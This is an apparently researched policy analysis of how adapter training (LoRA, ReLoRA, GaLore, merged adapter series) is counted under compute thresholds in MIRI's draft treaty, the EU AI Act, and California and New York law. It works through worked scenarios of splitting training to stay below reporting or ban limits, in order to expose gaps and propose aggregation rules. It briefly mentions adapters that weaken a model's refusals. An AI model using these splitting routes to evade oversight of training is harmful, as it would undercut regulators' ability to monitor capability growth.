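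### Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning here even at rank 1. They had expected this, because a right-or-wrong reward provides only about one bit of information per attempt, however long the answer is. Their run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the model they used has 3 million parameters.

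Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues made the adapter much smaller in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their adapter uses a few trainable numbers to combine fixed matrices derived from the model's weights and from random numbers. Training 13 of these numbers raised a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain. Supervised training, which teaches the model to imitate written answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do as well.

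An update this small can't contain much mathematics. It works because the base model can already solve many of the problems some of the time, and Qwen models may have seen similar ones in pretraining. Morris and colleagues got smaller gains from the same number of parameters with Llama models. Tan and colleagues found a corresponding limit when they planted secret codes in the training data. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was hardly ever rewarded.

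People already use this approach. *Tina* (2025) applied reinforcement learning with LoRA to an open 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had reasoning training. Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could also reproduce the result of a much larger project, the prominent reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on 5.3 million attempts. They haven't tested this, and their own largest experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model.

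A tiny adapter can still take a lot of compute to train. Suppose a developer had an 8-billion-parameter model generate 5.3 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, then trained a rank-1 adapter on them. Together, the two steps would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter GaLore run. An exemption based on rank or file size would cover all of this compute, so it is relevant that the draft treaty discussed in the next section limits post-training separately.

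### Merging one adapter after another

If a single adapter runs out of capacity, merging it into the model and starting a new one provides more. *Thai Financial Domain Adaptation of THaLLE* (Petchsod, Balee and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest real use of ReLoRA on an existing model. A Thai banking group's technology company adapted Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Thailand's licensing exams for investment consultants. The training had six stages: two of continued pretraining on study materials, two of supervised training, and two that taught the model to prefer correct answers.

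On practice exams with 100 questions in total, the base model got 58 right and the finished one 75. The improvement is real, but it is unclear how much ReLoRA contributed, because the report does not compare the six stages with a single adapter trained on the same data. The study materials also contained only 1.4 million tokens, about 1/15,000 of the number used in the longest runs of Biderman and colleagues, so a single adapter would have had ample capacity.

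A long series of adapters can also lose what the earlier ones learned. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, taught a model 100 small sets of questions and answers, one after another. When they kept training the same adapter, the model learned each set almost perfectly but remembered only 1.2% of the answers at the end. Neither merging after each set nor any of the other protections they tried preserved more than 12.5% on its own. Merging worked much better alongside replay, in which the model generates examples of earlier material to practise on, and the best combination of methods averaged 34.9%. All the methods damaged the model's general mathematics and knowledge.

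This is better evidence about a chain of separate fine-tunes than about pretraining. Zhang and colleagues presented each set only once, and they tested exact recall. Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so each adapter in a ReLoRA run trains on much the same mixture as the one before and is less likely to overwrite earlier learning.

The gains from adapters that different people have trained separately don't simply add up either. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that merging public adapters into one model at full strength lowered its GSM8K score by 10.5 points and its HumanEval score by 18.3. Merging them at half strength avoided the loss. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only 7.5% passed basic checks against their intended base model. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) merged adapters from a pool of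 nearly 1,000 that users had made for Llama 3.1 8B. The merged models beat the base model but did little better than one new adapter trained on the data used to tune the merge.

The most direct evidence that a series of merged adapters can continue pretraining is still ReLoRA's second stage, which starts from a saved checkpoint. Merged adapters improved the model in that stage, but at 1.3 billion parameters they improved it less in about 20,000 steps than ordinary training did in 10,000. None of these studies used merged adapters to continue pretraining a large published model over hundreds of billions of tokens, so nobody has shown that the method would produce a much stronger general model.

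But inefficiency alone would not make an exemption safe. Adapters took about four times as much compute as full training in the code experiment and perhaps twice as much in the ReLoRA run. A developer with plenty of hardware might accept the extra compute if the law capped ordinary training but not adapter training.

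## The MIRI draft treaty and its limits on training runs

The most detailed public text on this question is a draft treaty that would cap both adapter training and ordinary training. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work toward superintelligence, mainly by limiting the size of training runs, until developers can build it safely.

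The draft does not exempt adapters, and its limits apply the same way whatever an adapter's rank. However, the limits apply to each training run, and the draft has no express rule for adding runs together. A developer who merged a long series of adapters into one model could argue that each was a separate, small run.

No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for negotiators and call its numbers their best guesses. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, gives the same thresholds.

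### Definitions and thresholds

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, by gradients or any other search or learning method. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the run that first optimizes the parameters on large datasets to learn general patterns, before any adaptation to a particular task or field. Post-training is any later training run. All training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect also counts as post-training, even if it uses the same kind of text as pre-training.

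The draft sets three limits. The last column shows how long a run at each limit would take on 16 H100s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed.

| | FLOP | Rule for runs above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Report, approval and monitoring | 7 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | Ban on post-training | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | Ban on all training | 2 years |

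Under Article IV.3, runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval or oversight. For a larger run, the country where it takes place must notify the treaty's technical body in advance, supply the training code and a FLOP estimate, and give access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run before it starts. The technical body can later ask for checkpoints or order a pause.

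The draft treaty limits training compute as a proxy for what models can do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. They set the general ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models below that level to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. The threshold is a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

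The lower limit for post-training is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues think a treaty could not stop people from using these models but could stop them from making large modifications to them.

The MIRI draft treaty sets the threshold for monitoring at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. The draft allows owners to keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Models trained at the threshold scale had also appeared harmless. Monitoring runs above the threshold would help the treaty's technical body notice if algorithms were improving despite the limits on research.

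### How the draft counts adapter training

An adapter's numbers are parameters, so training an adapter of any rank is a training run under the draft. Even training the 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues would qualify. The draft measures a run by the number of mathematical operations performed, so an adapter run would count for at least about two thirds as much as an ordinary run on the same model and text.

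Low-precision arithmetic would not lower the FLOP count, because an 8-bit operation counts as a full one. Read literally, the definition also includes forward passes that the software repeats to save memory, which the European Commission leaves out. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities. For instance, the draft does not specify whether the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning count toward the run.

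Most of the experiments described so far are too small to need approval. The largest ReLoRA run used about a sixty-fifth of the compute at the monitored threshold, though Meta's GaLore run used about twice that threshold. The draft also allows much longer adapter runs than researchers have published. With a rank-256 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, 10²² FLOP is enough to train on about 300 billion tokens, 15 times as many as in the longest runs of Biderman and colleagues.

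A developer who starts from a downloaded model doesn't have to count the compute that went into it. But if the model is older than the treaty, all further training counts as post-training, and no single run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. An adapter exemption would leave a gap, and this limit closes much of it as long as a series of merged adapters counts as a single run.

### One run or many

Suppose a developer takes a 7-billion-parameter model that predates the treaty and trains 12 rank-256 adapters on it, merging each before starting the next. Each adapter takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the total is 1.08 × 10²³. This training is illegal if it counts as one run, because it exceeds the limit on post-training, but needs no approval if it counts as 12 runs. The 12 adapters would process about 3.3 trillion tokens in total, nearly as many as the main stage of OLMo-2-7B's pretraining.

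The treaty's text offers good reasons to count this as one run. Its definition covers any process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and the examples include curriculum training and large hyperparameter searches, which consist of many stages or trials. Scher and colleagues also describe the treaty as restricting "total training FLOP". If the developer planned all 12 adapters in advance and trained them on one shuffled body of text, it would be natural to treat the work as a single process with 11 restarts.

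But the draft also treats successive stages of training as separate runs. It defines post-training as a new run after pre-training, with its own limit. The limits can't always apply to a model's cumulative compute, since many older models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP and the draft still allows people to train them further.

The draft treaty has no express rule for adding training runs together in its fifteen articles, commentary or appendices. Scher and colleagues did guard against splitting in other places. Article V forbids countries from breaking up clusters of chips to escape registration, or rotating small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Under the commentary on Article VIII, a country remains responsible for banned research on its territory even if other parts of the project take place abroad. A lawyer for the developer could argue that Scher and colleagues would have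 written a similar rule for training runs if they had wanted one.

The closest wording about training itself is also in Article VIII, which restricts research into methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This might apply to someone who invented a training method for that purpose, but it fits ReLoRA and GaLore poorly because they were designed to save memory. It also gives officials no rule for counting runs. Article II presumes that unauthorized development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence, but that presumption helps only after someone has established that a run broke a limit.

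The better reading probably depends on who does the training. If one developer carries out a plan in 12 steps, treating the steps as one run fits both the definition and the treaty's purpose. If 12 strangers each modify a public model and publish the result, treating their work as one run would make the last one a violator because of what the others had done. Many real cases would fall in between, such as a company that updates its model every month with new data.

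An official would also have trouble collecting the figures. Countries have to report only runs above 10²² FLOP, so the technical body would receive no reports of the 12 adapters. Splitting a project into larger pieces would help the developer much less, because inspectors would see each piece's code and data and could refuse permission.

The limit on unmonitored chips protects the general ban better than it protects the limit on post-training. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 11 weeks to finish all 12 adapters. In a facility with 1,000 H100s, each adapter would take about two and a half hours. Inspectors there might see the whole series, but they would still need a rule for deciding whether it was allowed.

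This ambiguity is more serious in the treaty than in an ordinary regulation because Article XII allows countries to respond to prohibited work toward superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Governments would want to agree beforehand on what counts as a training run.

The draft treaty's own bodies could settle the matter without rewriting the treaty. The technical body may propose changes to definitions, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In an emergency, its director may also lower the FLOP thresholds immediately for 30 days. In a dispute over an ambiguous case, the accused country has five days to explain itself before the case can go to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding that its own developers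 had split up a run.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) already corrected one weakness of this kind by adding a memory limit to the definition of a chip cluster, to make it harder to spread training over many small sites. The change did not affect how runs are counted.

### Which limit applies to later stages of a new model

A new model raises a further question, because the pre-training limit is ten times the post-training limit. A hypothetical ReLoRA run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, started after the treaty takes effect, could use a third of its compute for the warm start and the rest for 40 merged adapters. This run would be more than 3,000 times the size of the largest published ReLoRA run, so it only illustrates how the treaty's text works.

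| How an official counts the training | Result |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Legal with approval |
| Pre-training of 1.7 × 10²³, then one post-training run of 3.3 × 10²³ | Adapter stage banned |
| Pre-training of 1.7 × 10²³, then 40 runs of 8.3 × 10²¹ | Only the warm start needs approval |

The top row seems the best reading. ReLoRA's adapters are trained on the same general text as the warm start, before any adaptation to a particular task, which matches the purpose of pre-training in the draft's definition. However, the definition also refers to the run that "initially" optimizes the parameters, which could be read as the warm start alone. GaLore's whole run is plainly pre-training because it starts from random weights.

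In the commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the 10²³ limit is meant for models created before the treaty, but the articles apply it to every post-training run. If the commentary prevailed, the adapter stage in the middle row would fall under the 10²⁴ limit and be legal with approval. A developer might then argue that merging an adapter into an old model creates a new one, which would raise the limit for the next run tenfold. An explicit rule that a merged model keeps the status of its base would prevent this.

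### Approved techniques and carve-outs

Under the draft treaty, training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. The draft's definition of AI methods includes optimizers, model architectures, training algorithms and ways of dividing work among chips. A developer would therefore need approval for the low-rank method, whether GaLore or an adapter method, as well as for the run.

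MIRI expects the whitelist to include algorithms that existed before the treaty and exclude later ones. LoRA, ReLoRA and GaLore would presumably be on it. If a monitored run used a better method invented afterwards, that would suggest someone had done prohibited research. The whitelist does not apply below 10²² FLOP, so a developer who could count each adapter as a separate run would escape this check too.

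Article VIII also restricts some research regardless of the size of the run. It covers work that would greatly reduce the computing power needed for general-purpose AI, and distributed training that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. LoRA-the-Explorer is the most likely of the low-rank methods to raise concern because it splits training across many separate workers. Its results so far are weak, and the technical body would have to decide whether further work on it needed monitoring or a ban.

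Article IV.4 lets the technical body make exceptions for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The director may add others that seem safe, subject to the council's veto. An exception can permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The named examples all describe the purpose of the training rather than its method. An exception for adapters would be a different kind of rule, because people can use an adapter for almost anything. The technical body could probably still adopt one under the general power. The exception would benefit only developers whose adapter runs are large enough to need approval, since small projects such as the $9 reasoning project are already far below 10²² FLOP.

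### The case for low limits and the objections

MIRI's main argument is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws predict how a model's loss falls as compute grows, but only for fixed algorithms and data, and loss does not translate easily into real-world abilities. The team compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

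They also expect the same compute to produce better models over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and think the recent rate may be faster. At a threefold rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ today. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² could match what now takes 10²⁴. The research restrictions are meant to slow this progress, but the team calls both thresholds a gamble. Negotiators would be betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with existing methods, and that 10²² is not enough even with methods someone develops illegally.

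These limits are low even for treaty proposals, which generally set lower thresholds than legislation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures, including MIRI's. The other three would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and none has a separate numerical ban on post-training. One of them, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute it uses. Developers would find it harder to avoid that rule by splitting up the training, but an official would have to judge whether each modification had made the model more capable.

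A reader replying to MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the European Union's threshold is 10 times as high and California's 100 times. The reader supported the proposal but warned that politicians might dismiss limits so far below existing law. One of the draft's authors answered that the post was about safety and agreed that political feasibility had probably shaped the existing thresholds. That answer is a fair defense of the reasoning, but it doesn't make the limits easier to adopt.

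Another reader argued that enforceability should come first. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, a developer would need only 27 hours on one H100. The reader argued that no government could realistically enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on one. MIRI partly concedes the point. The team gave ease of monitoring little weight and doubts that inspectors could reliably find clusters of 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise find that hidden computing capacity becomes much harder to detect as thresholds fall.

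A rule that adds up the compute of related runs would directly address the splitting of training into merged adapters, and it could leave the monitored threshold at 10²² FLOP. Moving the thresholds would not solve the problem. Raising the monitored threshold to 10²³ FLOP would let a developer do ten times as much training in each unreported piece. Lowering it to 10²¹ would require ten times as many pieces, but it would also bring many more small projects under supervision.

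## How EU and US law add up training compute

The EU and California both count later training toward a model's total, so a developer can't stay below their main thresholds by splitting its own run into a series of adapters and merging them. MIRI's draft treaty has no such express rule. The EU and California laws are weaker when training passes from one developer to another. In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model normally has no duties as a model provider unless the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

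### The EU's running total

The AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to be in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

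The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, responded to problems such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

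The Commission's guidelines explain how to work out the cumulative figure. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. (Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines. The European Commission's own page dates them to 18 July 2025.)

Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, likewise recommended counting compute by default and listing the exceptions. For an adapter, the count should include the passes through the frozen base model.

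The European Commission also says that a provider who combines the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, should include the compute used to train them. A developer using LoRA-the-Explorer would therefore add together the compute of its 32 workers, and one who merged a public adapter into a model would have to add the compute used to train that adapter. The total also includes the compute for generating non-public synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. This presumably covers the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. The draft treaty leaves open whether those answers count. Providers may leave out the compute for evaluations, failed experiments and training a larger model whose outputs they use for distillation.

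Under the guidelines, a provider can do little to reduce the compute counted for its own model by splitting the training run. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats everything the same provider, or a contractor on its behalf, does to the model afterwards as further development of that model. If the hypothetical ReLoRA run from the previous section, with its warm start and 40 merged adapters, took place in the EU, the Commission would count it as one model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, however many jobs the developer had divided the training into.

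Treating all versions as one model can also help the provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts in its FAQ that this grace period may still apply to a new release if it descends from the same pre-training run. A company could therefore keep merging adapters into an old model and selling the result under new names. The compute would still add up, but the company would keep the later deadline. The Commission notes that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the company has not published.

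### The one-third rule for other people's models

The one-third rule is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modifier has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of a fixed number instead. If the original model has systemic risk, that number is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other models it is 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose, so the limit is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

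In practice, the rule regulates nearly all adapter training more lightly. OLMo-2-7B took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in its main training stage, so the one-third limit is 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. A developer using ordinary training would reach this limit after 1.3 trillion tokens. With a low-rank adapter, which needs about two thirds as much arithmetic per token, the developer could train on nearly 2 trillion. The longest adapter runs of Biderman and colleagues used about 0.4% as much compute as OLMo's total.

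Modifiers who pass the limit become providers, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional. Their duties are also lighter. They have to document only the modification and the new data, and their copyright policy needs to cover only that data. But if the original model has systemic risk, they take on the full set of systemic-risk duties, starting with a notification to the Commission.

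This differs from an adapter exemption because a large enough adapter run still triggers duties. Officials also don't have to decide whether GaLore, ReLoRA or a factorized model counts as an adapter method, since only compute matters.

The Commission chose a relative limit to treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters, because modifying a large model takes more compute than modifying a small one with the same data. However, a model's compute also depends on how much text its developer used, so the rule gives more room to people who modify models trained on more text. One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so a modifier could use ordinary training on 1.1 trillion tokens before reaching a third of the original compute. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier could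 use 12 trillion.

The Commission first proposed a fixed and much lower limit. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models Becoming Applicable*, the draft would have treated a modified model as new if the modification took more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For OLMo-2-7B, the final rule allows more than 15 times as much compute. The draft test could also apply to a provider fine-tuning its own model. The final test applies only to downstream actors, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

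### Successive modifications of 30%

The one-third rule does not clearly cover repeated modifications. Suppose a developer downloads a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and modifies it several times, each time using 30% as much compute. The result depends on whether the 30% is measured against the original model or the most recently modified version. The table gives all amounts in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

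| Modification | Compute, at 30% of the original | Model's total | Compute, at 30% of the latest version | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1.60 | 0.39 | 1.69 |
| Third | 0.30 | 1.90 | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| Fifth | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.86 | 3.71 |
| Tenth | 0.30 | 4.00 | 3.18 | 13.79 |

If each modification's compute is always measured against the original model's, ten modifications bring the model to four times its initial compute, and it takes 31 modifications to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. If it is measured against the latest version's, each modification raises the limit for the next, and the ninth takes the model past 10²⁵ FLOP.

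The guidelines better support using the original model as the denominator. They compare the modification with "the training compute of the original model" and distinguish downstream modifiers from the "original provider". A modification below the limit doesn't normally create a new model with a new provider, so there is no reason for it to change the denominator. Someone who passes the limit becomes the provider of a new model, and it would make sense to measure the next modification against that model. On this reading, the second modification in the right-hand half of the table would already exceed the limit, because it uses 39% of the original model's compute.

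Even with a fixed denominator, it is unclear whether successive modifications add up. If they do, the developer passes the limit with the second one, at 60%; otherwise the developer can keep modifying the model indefinitely without passing it. The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and have no clause that adds successive ones. The lifecycle rule, which would have settled the question, covers only the original provider, and the Commission says different considerations apply to other actors.

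The Commission could still treat a planned series, such as the 12 merged adapters in the previous section, as one modification. Compute is only an indicator and the Commission assesses each case individually, so it could reasonably compare the finished model with the original.

If the base were OLMo-2-7B, each of those 12 adapters, at 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, would use about 5.5% of the original compute. Together they would use about 66%, twice the limit. Each adapter would have exceeded the draft's fixed limit by itself.

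The margin of error allowed in compute estimates makes the limit even less precise. The Commission accepts estimates that providers honestly believe to be accurate within 30%. A modification reported at 30% of the original compute could therefore have used 39%, even if the figure for the original were exact.

### Several developers in the EU

If three unrelated developers each add 30% of the original model's training compute, the final model has used 1.9 times the original amount, but none of the three has passed the limit alone. The guidelines do not add their work together, which is sensible for hobbyists who build on one another's public models.

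A model could cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone having the corresponding duties. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another developer independently modifies it using 2.4 × 10²⁴ more. The guidelines count the compute behind the initial weights, so the modified model's total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under Article 51. But the second developer used only 30% of the original's compute and so would not normally be the modified model's provider, and the first company is not responsible for the modification.

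The Commission could try to close this gap by arguing that crossing 10²⁵ FLOP is itself a significant change in systemic risk. It can also designate individual models as having systemic risk, but there must still be a provider to carry out the duties.

The rules are easier to apply when developers coordinate their work. When several organizations build a model for a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, although the consortium itself may be. If one company arranged for three others to train adapters and then released the merged model, officials could treat that company as the provider of the whole model. They would still have to prove the arrangement, which the compute rules don't help them do.

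### Criticism of the one-third rule

Lawyers have mostly criticized the rule as uncertain. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The firm suggests that providers and their customers address this in their contracts. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that whether a change is significant must still be assessed case by case.

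The fallback limits partly address this criticism by giving a number to modifiers who can't discover the original compute. But that number can be far from a third of the real total. For the model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a modifier who knows that figure and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 80 times lower, for one who doesn't. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to ask for the figure, and providers who want others to build on their models have a reason to publish it.

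A more basic objection to using compute at all is that fine-tuning can increase a model's capabilities with far less compute than pre-training, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes. The article recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues warn that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because developers now gain so much from other techniques. The low-compute code adapter of Biderman and colleagues and the adapters that weaken a model's refusals, both described earlier, support this. The same collection of studies for the Commission includes a proposal to identify new models by changes in their behaviour instead.

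The Commission defends its approach mainly as proportionate. A spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many European businesses modify existing models and should not face undue burdens for small changes. In its guidelines, the Commission also says that compute is reasonably easy to estimate and that it may change its approach as the technology develops.

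This is a good reason not to regulate every fine-tune, but it doesn't address dangerous fine-tunes that use little compute. In principle, the Commission could still find that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. However, its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A developer who stayed below that level could fairly claim to have relied on official advice.

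### Earlier American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first compute threshold in American policy. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not make clear whether later fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked it when he took office in 2025.

This ambiguity mattered because there was no agreed way to measure training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out fine-tuning. A developer following that practice could have excluded the compute used to train a series of merged adapters. An official could have replied that a model is "trained" with all the compute that went into shaping its weights. The order also gave no rule for adding up compute used by different developers.

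California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as a "covered model derivative". According to a California State Assembly analysis, an official body called the Frontier Model Division would have set the thresholds from 2027.

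The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the bill's initial 10²⁶ threshold for new models, so it resembled the EU's one-third rule but was a fixed number, which avoids the growing denominator in the 30% example. A fixed number alone doesn't determine whether two fine-tunes of 2 × 10²⁵ operations each count as one of 4 × 10²⁵.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. The National Law Review gives its effective date as 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later. The law focuses on transparency about catastrophic risks and applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

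SB 53 settles whether later training counts toward the compute total, which the executive order left open. In the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative.

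The compute for all the adapters that one developer merges into a model therefore adds up. If a company pretrained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then merged 20 adapters that took 10²⁴ each, the eleventh would push the total past the threshold. The company seems to have a weak case for arguing that each adapter was too small to be a "material" modification, because the clause specifically mentions fine-tuning and covers "any" of it.

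The law is less clear when a company starts from somebody else's model. Suppose one developer trains the base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. Counting the original run brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would make the result a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second developer itself used only a fifth of the threshold amount.

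Under the more natural reading, neither developer is a frontier developer on these facts. The counting clause covers modifications that "the developer" makes, which suggests one developer's own work, and the first developer never reached 10²⁶. A regulator could argue that the clause includes the original training run without saying who must have carried it out, and a court would have to decide. If several developers each add a small part, the first reading leaves all of them outside the law, however large the final total.

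SB 53 combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates to determine who counts as a large frontier developer, with additional duties, but it doesn't expressly combine their compute. The compute definition refers only to "a person". A parent company that planned the whole project might still qualify because the definition includes anyone who "initiated the training".

Even a developer that clearly falls under SB 53 does not automatically have to publish a new report when it later adds an adapter. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) says that large developers must define in their safety frameworks when a model is "substantially modified enough to require" a new report. Many small merges could together change a model substantially even if each one fell below the developer's own standard. A framework that compared each version with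 the last one the developer reported on would avoid this.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. How New York counts merged adapters depends on whether the amended definition includes California's clause on later fine-tuning. If it does, the compute for one developer's adapters would be added together, and the law would be as unclear as California's about adapters from different developers. If the threshold refers only to a model's training, without that clause, the same question would arise as under Executive Order 14110.

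The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, has not become law. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban based on traits would not require adding up compute, because a model with those traits would be illegal whether one developer built it in a single run or several built it by merging adapters. The pause would be easier to avoid by splitting up training. Unless the bill's definition of development expressly covers fine-tuning and other changes to existing models, a developer could argue that training adapters on a finished model is not development.

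## What an inspector could detect

A rule that adds up the compute of merged adapters is enforceable only if an inspector can find out which adapters went into which model. Measurements from outside the chips can show that training is happening and give rough bounds on its size, but an inspector needs the weights themselves or reliable records of them to connect one run with the next.

Two cases show the difficulty. In the first, a developer trains the 12 rank-256 adapters from the treaty example on a 7-billion-parameter model, merging each into the model before starting the next, and ends up with one heavily trained model. In the second, 12 unconnected customers of a cloud company each train one adapter of the same size on the same public model, which produces 12 separate models.

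The detection studies described here cover ordinary training and, in two cases, LoRA. Their implications for ReLoRA and GaLore are inferred from how those methods work.

### Chip-hours

Both cases take 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 30,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed for the treaty. ReLoRA's adapter stage saves only part of the computation in ordinary training and GaLore saves none, so a large run with either method still uses many chip-hours. The total is a good indicator of how much training took place, but an inspector can't tell from it whether the hours went into one model or 12.

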